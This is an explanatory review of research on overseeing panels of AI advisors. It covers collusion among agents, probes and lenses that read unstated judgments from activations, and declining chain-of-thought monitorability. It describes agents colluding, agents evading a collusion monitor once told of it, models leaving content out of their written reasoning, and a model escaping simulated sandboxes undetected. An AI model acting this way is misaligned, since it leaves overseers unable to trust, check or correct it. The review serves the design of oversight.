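*Preserving Disagreement* (Sela, 2026) combines separate contexts with different models in a system called the AI Council. The system considers policy questions that have no correct answer, and is meant to show where different values lead. Three models debate for three rounds, each arguing for one option. Seven evaluators then read the whole debate and rank the options without seeing one another's rankings. Each evaluator has instructions to judge from one perspective, such as security, simplicity or performance.

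Sela ran 120 deliberations on two questions. For each question, 25 runs used the same small model in every role, and 35 gave each of the seven roles a different model with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Sela then measured *first-choice concentration*. If v of the seven evaluators choose the most popular option, it is

(v − 7/3)/(7 − 7/3).

This is 100% when all seven agree and would be zero if they could divide exactly evenly. (Sela's printed formula rounds 7/3 down to 2, but the reported figures match the unrounded version.)

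| Panel | Child welfare | Housing |
|---|---|---|
| One model in every role | 70.9% | 46.0% |
| A different model for each role | 46.1% | 22.9% |
| Different models, weighted by coherence | 40.8% | 26.6% |

The average size of the largest group fell from 5.6 evaluators to 4.5 in the child welfare scenario and from 4.5 to 3.4 in the housing scenario.

The child welfare question was how to balance keeping families together against protecting children. Intensive support for families, which offered more resources than the other options, won all 25 runs with one model and 32 of the 35 with different models. Mixing models therefore added minority votes but rarely changed the result. The housing options were rent control, looser building rules and more public housing. With one model, public housing won 23 of 25 runs. With different models, rent control won 15, public housing 12 and looser rules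 3, and 5 were tied. A city that consulted only the single-model panel would have seen a strong preference for public housing that largely disappeared when the panel used different models.

Low concentration doesn't prove that the evaluators were following their assigned values. Seven random votes among three options would average about 29% concentration, which is higher than the mixed panel's 22.9% on housing. The evaluators weren't voting at random, though. The one assigned to pragmatism chose public housing in 91% of runs, while those assigned to performance and risk-taking each chose looser rules in 74%. But each role always had the same model, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the value from that of the model. The debaters' models changed too, so the evaluators in the mixed runs were reading different arguments.

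Sela next had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, score how coherently each evaluator had argued from its assigned value, without showing it the rankings. For child welfare, weighting the votes by these scores made them less concentrated, because the least coherent evaluators mostly backed the favourite. For housing, it made them more concentrated, because the two most coherent roles both favoured looser rules, and it changed the winner in 19 of the 35 runs. An overseer who gives more weight to well-argued answers may therefore remove disagreement along with bad reasoning. Sela recommends reporting both the weighted and the unweighted results.

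Three earlier versions of the system asked evaluators to reconsider, and all three failed. In the first, evaluators read summaries of everyone else's criticisms and switched to whichever option nobody had criticized, often one that none of them had originally supported. In the second, they read criticism only from an opposing perspective, and a single relevant counterargument was enough to change their position. In the third, they reread their own reasoning to look for inconsistencies, and no evaluator changed its vote in ten runs. Sela concludes that models of this size either keep their position or abandon it entirely. Larger models may do better, but with weak advisors the exchange step in the company's protocol could do more harm than good.

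The company also shouldn't expect mixing models to have as large an effect. Whether a release is safe has a right answer, and Sela cites earlier research in which mixing models did not reduce convergence on questions with right answers.

### When to overturn a majority

If two advisors call the release safe and the third doesn't, the company needs some way to judge whether the third is right. Let P be the probability that the minority is right, and suppose that one side must be. Overturning the majority then changes the expected number of correct decisions by

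P − (1 − P) = 2P − 1,

so it helps only if P is above 50%.

In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained a program to estimate P from the record of a debate. Three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic first answered 1,754 benchmark questions alone. They then debated for two rounds, stating each time whether they had changed their answer and why. The debates ended in a two-to-one split on 686 questions, and the minority was right on 175 of these (25.5%). Always siding with the minority would have lowered overall accuracy by 19 percentage points.

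The program combines many small decision trees and isn't a language model. It uses 22 features of the debate, such as how often each side changed its answer, whether the minority held out and added new arguments, and how much support each side's reasoning received. Eight of these come from GPT-4o, which rated the arguments without knowing the right answer. The program overturns the majority only if its estimate of P exceeds a threshold of 0.60 to 0.94, depending on the benchmark. The researchers set these thresholds so that the program would preserve at least 95% of correct majorities.

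| Method | Correct reversals | Wrong reversals | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | +1.7 points |
| GPT-4o reading the debate | 70 | 94 | −1.4 points |
| Always siding with the minority | 175 | 511 | −19.2 points |

He and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's poor result to blind spots it shares with the debaters. That may be part of the reason, but GPT-4o also had no cautious threshold for overruling a majority. It found more of the correct minorities than the program did, but it also reversed far too many correct majorities.

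The 1.7-point gain is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the thresholds using the same predictions on which they measured the gain. With one threshold for all six benchmarks, the best gain was 1.1 points. The program did best on mathematics, where all 11 of its reversals were correct, and worst on common-sense questions, where 2 of 5 were wrong. It never reopens a unanimous answer, and on 15.7% of the questions no side was correct.

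The company could use such a program to decide which disagreements to investigate. The 48 cases it picked out were 7% of the splits but contained 22% of the correct minorities. If the company responds to a flag by running another test, a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary test. To train the program, the company would need a record of past splits with known outcomes. The GPT-4o ratings are optional, since removing them lowered the gain only to 1.4 points. Most of the useful information was in the record of who changed, who held out and who supported whom, which the company's protocol would keep anyway.

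### A test for too much agreement

The company can also check whether its advisors disagree as often as independent advisors would. Three independent advisors who are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions should be unanimous on 52% of them. On 100 questions, the expected number of unanimous answers is 52, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.52 × 0.48), or about 5. The chance of 65 or more is less than 1%. If the company finds 90, more than seven standard deviations above the expected number, the simple model of independent advisors must be wrong.

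One possible explanation is that some questions are harder than others. Suppose all three advisors are always right on 60 easy questions and guess on the other 40. Each still averages 80%, but they are now unanimous on an average of 60 + 40 × 0.25 = 70 questions. Difficulty alone can't raise that average further, as long as each advisor has at least an even chance of being right on every question.

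Without any contact, the advisors could be unanimous on 90 questions only if some questions misled them. For example, each advisor could always be right on 76 questions and have a one-in-six chance of being right on each of the other 24. Each would again average 80%, and they would be unanimous on about 90. Their answers to any given question would be independent, but they would tend to make the same mistakes, so their errors would be correlated even though no advisor had influenced another.

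If the company knows the right answers, it can work out how often the advisors agree on a wrong one. Three advisors that are each right on 80 of 100 questions give 240 correct answers in total. Each of the 10 split questions has one or two correct answers, so together they account for 10 to 20 of the 240. The three advisors must therefore have all been right on 74 to 76 questions and all wrong on 14 to 16, which means about one unanimous answer in six was wrong. Independent advisors would all be wrong on fewer than one question in 100, on average.

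The company can't tell from the count of 90 what caused the agreement, but sealed first answers narrow the possibilities. If the advisors were unanimous on 55 questions before the exchange and 90 after it, the exchange accounts for the increase, through persuasion or conformity. If they were already unanimous on 90 before the exchange, the company should suspect shared errors, a leak between sessions, or coordination that needed no messages. It could then repeat some of the questions with different evidence or with advisors from outside the panel.

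### Rewards for breaking ranks

The European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion for fixing prices, but one of them, MAN, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. Idowu and colleagues suggest treating AI agents the same way, by sparing the first one to report a scheme and penalizing the rest.

In *Breaking the Secret*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested rewards for reporting collusion among simulated robots controlled by language models. The robots could gain by monopolizing tasks or blocking other robots. Each agent paid a deposit in advance. An agent could anonymously report a scheme and collect its partners' deposits, but it had to put down a second deposit, which it lost if the report was false.

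With no deposit at stake, the models colluded every time. With the models' randomness at its lowest setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro's collusion rate fell to zero at a deposit of 1,000, ten times the payment for a task, while DeepSeek-V3.2's fell to zero only at 2,000. In another test, removing anonymity raised DeepSeek's collusion rate from 63% to 85% with a deposit of 1,000. Removing the reward raised GPT-5.4's rate from 53% to 67% with a deposit of 500.

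These agents were playing a game with explicit payoffs, and Liu and colleagues assume that agents try to maximize them. Points or other rewards can influence an AI advisor only if its training or instructions make it pursue them, or if they bring something else it wants, such as being consulted again. The advisor must also expect the overseer to deliver the reward, and it must care about whichever version of itself receives it. Idowu and colleagues note that developers can copy, modify or reset an agent at almost no cost, which could erase both its rewards and its penalties.

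Suppose the company's three advisors each deposit D points, and the first to report a scheme receives the other two deposits. An advisor that would gain g points by going along with the scheme does better by reporting it if 2D is greater than g. But an advisor that wants the release approved for its own sake might not report the scheme for any number of points.

The advisor also has to recognize collusion before it can report it. Agents can learn to coordinate through training without representing what they do as collusion, in which case they would not know to report it. Even advisors that could notice a scheme may stay silent, as the innocent agents did in Kaushik and colleagues' experiment.

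The company would then have to check the report. In Liu and colleagues' system, a manager watches whether the accused agents go on to behave as described. That works for robots that block a path, but watching three advisors answer "safe" wouldn't show whether they had agreed to say so or believed it. A test of the release could show that the answer was wrong, but not that anyone colluded. If the company rewards accusations it can't check, two dishonest advisors could accuse an honest one. Agents could also take turns colluding and reporting to collect the rewards.

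Sealed bidding is easier to apply to AI advisors because the overseer doesn't have to verify a confession. In a sealed auction, a cartel member can undercut the others before they find out. Likewise, an advisor whose answer is sealed can break an agreement with other advisors before they find out. The company should not later tell the advisors who said what, because any that remember could punish the defector next time.

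Many agencies rotate inspectors so that they don't grow too close to the firms they inspect. For AI advisors, rotation would mean changing which models work together and clearing their memories between questions. This would remove the kind of shared history that Dineen and colleagues' pairs needed for their hidden messages. It wouldn't remove habits from training, which copies of one model would still share. If the company replaces the models themselves, it also loses the record of past accuracy that it uses to decide how far to trust each one.

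### What isolation costs

Suppose one advisor sees from the logs that the software resends some payments around midnight, and another sees from the code that a repeated payment can charge the customer twice. Either fact might look minor without the other. Both advisors could honestly report a low risk in their sealed answers, and a vote would approve the release.

The exchange step is meant for cases like this. It can still fail if the advisors hold back their objections, since in Mansuri and colleagues' model discussion can overturn a wrong majority only if agents withhold dissent rarely enough. If every advisor has seen the same material, they have little to tell each other, so the company could skip the exchange and combine their sealed answers with little loss. If the advisors have different evidence, the company should let them share it.

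Two of the measures in the table therefore conflict. Giving the advisors different evidence protects the panel against some shared errors, but it also gives them a good reason to communicate, and any message that can carry a useful fact can also carry a hidden signal. The sealed first answer doesn't resolve this conflict, but it preserves a record from before the exchange and requires only one extra answer from each advisor.

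### Showing the disagreement to people

People may not make good use of the disagreement this protocol preserves. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system. The system assessed each car once from its photographs and once from its specifications, then gave a combined verdict. Some participants saw only the verdict, and others also saw the two assessments. The researchers chose the cars so that the verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed, which meant that agreement did not indicate accuracy.

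| Participants' response | Verdict only | Assessments also shown |
|---|---|---|
| *Assessments agreed:* followed correct advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| *Assessments agreed:* rejected wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| *Assessments disagreed:* followed correct advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| *Assessments disagreed:* rejected wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

People followed the advice more often when they saw agreement, whether the advice was right or wrong, but seeing disagreement had almost no effect. Ignoring the disagreement was reasonable here because it didn't help predict whether the verdict was correct, but people were wrong to treat agreement as proof, especially as both assessments came from the same model. Trusting the system more still helped overall because it was better at the task than the participants, who were right on 62% to 67% of the cars depending on what they saw.

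In other experiments, people have reacted to disagreement, though not always usefully. Mishra and colleagues cite work by Lu and colleagues in which a dissenting second opinion made people rely less on an AI, whether or not the AI was correct. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants became less confident when their panel of three predictors split and more confident when it was unanimous. Advice from panels of five didn't help when the panel split three to two, but it improved accuracy in all three tasks when the panel split four to one. People may find it easier to use advice with a single dissenter than advice that is almost evenly divided.

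Showing people every change in an AI's answer may also affect their confidence more than their decisions. In a small study in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), some participants became less confident after seeing ChatGPT change its answers. But participants changed their own answer between the two parts of the study in only 3 of 47 cases.

Mishra and colleagues propose showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, stating what the conflict means for reliability, and explaining the conflict instead of giving each side's case separately. They haven't tested these ideas. The first would avoid the persuasive effect of visible agreement, but an overseer also needs to know how often the advisors' unanimous answers have been wrong.

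The company could ask its release manager to record a judgment before seeing the panel's, as Tsuchiya and Baba's participants did. The display could then show that two advisors expect the release to work, that one expects it to fail, and that they disagree about whether a repeated payment can charge a customer twice. It could also show which test would settle that question, and that the majority was right in three out of four past splits.

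## Can a judgment a model did not state be read from its internal activity?

The sealed answers in the company's protocol are still the advisors' own reports, so colluding advisors can agree on them in advance. An overseer that runs the models on its own computers can also examine the many numbers a model computes while producing an answer, which never appear in its text. Researchers have begun testing whether these numbers contain a judgment that the model didn't report.

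### Probes and lenses

A language model processes text in layers. For each token, a layer produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*, which the next layer modifies. The model converts the last layer's activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The tokens with the highest scores are the most likely to come next.

A *probe* is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. To build one for collusion, a researcher collects activations from colluding and honest agents, then fits a weight w to each number h so that the total

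s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ + …

is high for the colluders and low for the others. The fit uses whatever separates the two groups. If the colluders in the examples also wrote longer messages, s may mostly measure length. A probe for unsafe code that learns from an engineer's verdicts may likewise detect what the engineer would conclude, much like the models in Friedl and colleagues' proof.

A *lens* translates activations into words and needs no labelled examples. The *logit lens* takes the activations h from an earlier layer and applies the model's final conversion to them, as if the layers in between didn't exist. The *Jacobian lens* first multiplies h by a matrix J, which records how a small change at that layer affects the last layer on average:

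logit lens = W · norm(h)

Jacobian lens = W · norm(Jh)

Here norm rescales the numbers and W converts them into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Both lenses rank all the tokens, so a researcher can check where a particular word ranks before the model has written anything.

### A fact the answer depends on

*Silent Dissent*, an October 2026 study, applied both lenses to agents that had given in to a majority. The researchers first tried the most direct reading, which was to look for an agent's own multiple-choice letter at the moment it stated a different one. They checked this method on cases where they knew the letters differed because a coordinator had told the agent what to report regardless of its own answer. The agent's own letter ranked first in 0 of 1,000 cases. The method found the original letter in only about 6% of agents that gave in to their peers, but because it had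 failed the check, this low rate was not evidence that the rest had been persuaded.

The researchers then looked for a fact that the answer depends on. To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located, a model has to get from the church to Spain and from Spain to Madrid, but the word "Spain" doesn't have to appear in the text. An agent first completed statements like this alone, and the researchers kept the ones it got right. Three scripted peers then all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the agent completed the statement again.

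The researchers checked whether, just before the model answered, the lens ranked "Spain" among the top 100 tokens out of a vocabulary of 128,000 to 262,000. They measured how often the unstated fact reached the top 100 and subtracted the rate for a control, such as a country that appeared nowhere in the conversation. A result of 0.85 means the unstated fact's rate was 85 percentage points higher than the control's. They recorded the layers, question types and hypotheses for each of four open models before collecting the test data.

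| Model | Gave in | Trace of the original fact | Gave in, first answer hidden | Trace, first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

In three of the models, agents that stated the majority's answer still represented the fact behind their own answer. These figures come from the Jacobian lens. The logit lens found at most 0.06 in the same layers, though its disadvantage depends on the top-100 cutoff. In a comparison of ranks without a cutoff, it did about as well as the Jacobian lens in the larger Qwen model and slightly better in Gemma. The Sagrada Familia example is also simpler than the data. In three of the four models, no agent gave in to the majority on a capital-city question, so their results come from questions such as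 which country a person was born in, where the unstated fact is the city of birth.

An agent's earlier answer stayed in the conversation, so a model might have inferred "Spain" from its own earlier answer, "Madrid", rather than from the question. To test this, the researchers replaced the earlier answer with a note that the agent had submitted one. All four models, including Llama, still represented the original fact, and so did agents that had never answered before. A model can therefore work out the fact from the question while stating the majority's answer.

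Hiding the answer also raised the rate at which agents gave in from 8% to 89% in the smaller Qwen model, but lowered it in Llama. In the company's protocol, it may therefore matter whether each advisor can see its own sealed answer when it gives its final one. The company would have to test this on its own models, since the effect differs between models.

### What the trace doesn't show

Finding a fact represented in an agent's internal activity doesn't show that the agent believes it. On average, agents that gave in also represented the fact behind their *peers'* answer, at 0.40, 0.16 and 0.21 in the first three models. In the larger Qwen model and Gemma, this is nearly as strong as the trace of the fact behind their own answer. A lens that finds both Spain and Italy doesn't reveal which one the agent accepts.

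The researchers also tried to restore the original answer by adding the lens's direction for the original fact to the activations. At the most effective strength, the original answer became the most likely next word in 41% of cases in the smaller Qwen model and 19% in the larger one, compared with 8% and 9% when they added the direction for an unrelated fact. Adding the original fact's direction had no effect in Gemma or Llama, although adding the direction for the answer itself worked in all four models. They chose the most effective strength after seeing the results, and the difference in the larger Qwen model could be due to chance.

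An overseer learns even less from a missing trace. The trace was between 0.48 and 0.79 when agents answered alone. When a coordinator told them what to answer regardless of what they believed, it fell to 0.25 in the smaller Qwen model and to between 0.00 and 0.04 in the others. An agent that already knows what it has to say may never work out its own answer. Advisors that have agreed to call every release safe could likewise have no private judgment of this release for a lens to find.

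The overseer also has to know which word to look for. With a cutoff at the top 10 tokens, the trace fell to 0.12 in the smaller Qwen model and vanished in the other three. In free debates among three copies of a model, the researchers dealt with this by ranking only the copies' initial answers and counting the highest-ranked one as an agent's hidden vote. In the first round of discussion, the hidden votes gave a less accurate result than the stated ones in every model, by 2 to 8 percentage points. The hidden votes did better only in later rounds with the larger Qwen model, after many of its agents had switched to answers that no peer had given. The researchers couldn't explain why.

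Those debates gave some support to the main finding outside the scripted setting. Only Llama had enough agents that gave in to a real peer, and its 29 cases had a trace of 0.20. But the method needs facts whose two steps the model already knows, and these made up only 3% to 9% of the collection. The researchers also planned a test in which the unstated fact was a person, but dropped it when the preliminary data failed their own criteria. A judgment that a release is safe may not depend on any single fact that can be named.

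### Do collusion detectors find a decision or an instruction?

An overseer worried about collusion could settle for a warning that some advisors are working together, without learning each one's private judgment. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, trained probes on simulated committees and tested them on other tasks in the NARCBench benchmark. They report *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen colluding case scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a blackjack game where colluders signalled in public, the best method scored 0.99 to 1.00 on each of four open models. Claude Sonnet, given the transcripts and some examples, identified 11 of 20 colluding games.

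A probe scores one agent at a time, so the overseer needs a rule for combining the scores. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, test a rule that compares every possible group C of suspects with the rest of the n agents:

S(C) = (average score in C − average score outside C) / √[1/|C| + 1/(n − |C|)],

where |C| is the number of suspects. If the company's advisors score 0.2, 2.8 and 3.0, the last two together get 2.7/√1.5, or about 2.2, which is more than any other group. But if all three collude and all score 3.0, every group gets zero, because no honest advisor is left for comparison. An overseer that fears collusion by the whole panel should look at the highest single score instead. Rose and colleagues found that no rule was best on every task.

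Mohsin and Rahman's main point is that a probe could get a near-perfect score on NARCBench by detecting the instruction to collude, since every colluder had received it and no honest agent had. They therefore reran the benchmark's committee scenarios with a third kind of agent. It received the same instruction plus a note that it had decided not to collude, and it refused in the private channel.

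They trained one probe by the published method and a second with agents that refused included among its honest examples. For a third, they gave every agent the same instruction, told it that going along was its own decision, and trained the probe to distinguish the agents that went along from those that refused. The table gives the AUROC for each probe.

| Comparison | Published method | Trained with refusers | Trained on free choices |
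|---|---|---|---|
| Colluders and refusers | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| The same, with the instruction and private messages removed | – | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Free choice: joiners and refusers | – | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Goal trained into the weights, and honest training | – | 0.995 | 0.928 |

The published method couldn't distinguish colluders from agents that had refused. The second probe separated them perfectly, but mostly by detecting the text of the instruction and the note. When Mohsin and Rahman passed the same messages through the model without that text, the probe's score fell to 0.61. Removing the text also gave the probe inputs unlike its training data, which may account for part of the drop. In a second task, where boards of AI reviewers decided whether to merge flawed code, the score fell from 1.00 to 0.75. A second published detector, which looks for unusual activations, flagged 88% of colluders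 and 85% of refusers.

The probe trained on free choices still scored 0.73 without the instruction, so some signal of the decision remains. But the probe is a weak alarm. With a threshold that flags 1% of honest groups, it caught 45% of collusion attempts. If the company's panel colluded on 10 of 1,000 releases, the alarm would sound about 14 times and be right four or five times, which could justify another test but not an accusation. More training examples didn't improve the probe, and its worst false alarms came from agents that had privately agreed on something honest.

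The last row of the table reports a test of collusion without any instruction. Mohsin and Rahman trained one version of the model on colluders' replies, with the instruction removed, and another on the replies of honest agents that had coordinated. Both versions then received the same honest prompts. The first voted for the colluders' option 96% of the time, and the second never did. Both probes distinguished the two versions, even on messages written before any colluder had argued for that option in public.

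This is the best evidence that a probe can detect a hidden goal, although the probes may have picked up traces of how the training replies were written. The thresholds also did not carry over. The probe trained with refusers flagged every group with the hidden goal, but also 21% of the groups with honest training. The probe trained on free choices flagged none of the groups with honest training, but only 14% of those with the hidden goal.

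Neither result covers advisors that start colluding without being told to. Mohsin and Rahman's probe performed at chance on recorded cases where agents did this openly, while a simple classifier based on word counts scored 0.89. Rose and colleagues also had only partial success detecting uninstructed collusion, and in one of their test environments the agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 cases. An overseer therefore can't rely on the transcript or the probes alone.

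Agents can also evade the monitor. When Mohsin and Rahman told agents about it, the share of attempts it caught fell from 87% to 71%, and to 55% when they also told the colluders to evade it. They didn't test agents trained to beat the probe.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an overseer can read it without a probe. If the third advisor writes that the payment code looks faulty but that it will defer to the other two, the company can read its private judgment there. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended monitoring this text for signs of intended misbehaviour, but warned that the opportunity to do so might be fragile.

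A model's written reasoning is informative only if the model needs it to reach its answer and can't easily control what it reveals. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at following instructions about this reasoning. They often wrote that they were failing to follow the instructions, but still didn't follow them.

By December, the UK AI Security Institute had found both conditions weakening. In its tests of frontier models before release, many of the properties that monitors depend on were weakening, some faster than expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). According to a Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was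 about 6 minutes. Judging a code change might take a model less thought than the 40-minute problems, so its written reasoning might omit the step that decided the answer.

Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models do this without being asked. The result still matters for collusion, because leaving an agreement out of their reasoning would help advisors hide it.

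In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), the researchers expect written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models improve. Models whose initial training made them better at predicting text could also reason better without writing, and reinforcement learning could give models more control over what they wrote. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect proxies for how well a monitor would do.

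Watching only what models do does not fully replace other kinds of monitoring. The institute also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the escape attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and it comes from a pre-release version without safeguards.

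### What access each method needs

| Method | Access to the model | What else the overseer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a fresh copy | Ordinary use | Nothing |
| Written reasoning | The full reasoning text | A person or model to read it |
| Lens | Activations from the middle layers, and the model's weights to fit the lens | The words to look for |
| Probe | Activations for every message from every advisor | Labelled examples, and honest cases from the same task to set the threshold |
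| Adding a direction | The ability to change activations while the model runs | A direction to add |

A company that buys its advisors from closed providers can usually only question a fresh copy of an advisor. Sometimes it can also read the advisor's reasoning, but some providers show a summary instead of the full text. A fresh copy is often enough to check for conformity, because a fresh copy of the third advisor gives a full answer about the release, whereas a lens gives a list of words.

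Probes matter more for detecting collusion, because a fresh copy with the same hidden goal may repeat the agreed answer. But they are hard to use on a panel of models from different developers. Each developer could run a probe on its own model and report how far the score was from that model's usual range, without revealing its activations. Someone would still have to combine the scores, and the company would have to trust developers to report suspicious results about their own products. Mohsin and Rahman's experiments used the same base model for every agent, so they don't show whether scores from different models would be comparable.

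The company could instead build its panel from open models, which it can inspect fully, but they would be weaker advisors than the best closed models. It would also have to reset the alarm's threshold for its own work. When Mohsin and Rahman applied a threshold set to flag 1% of honest committees to code review, it flagged 2.5% of honest groups. Resetting the threshold requires only a record of honest reviews and no examples of collusion.
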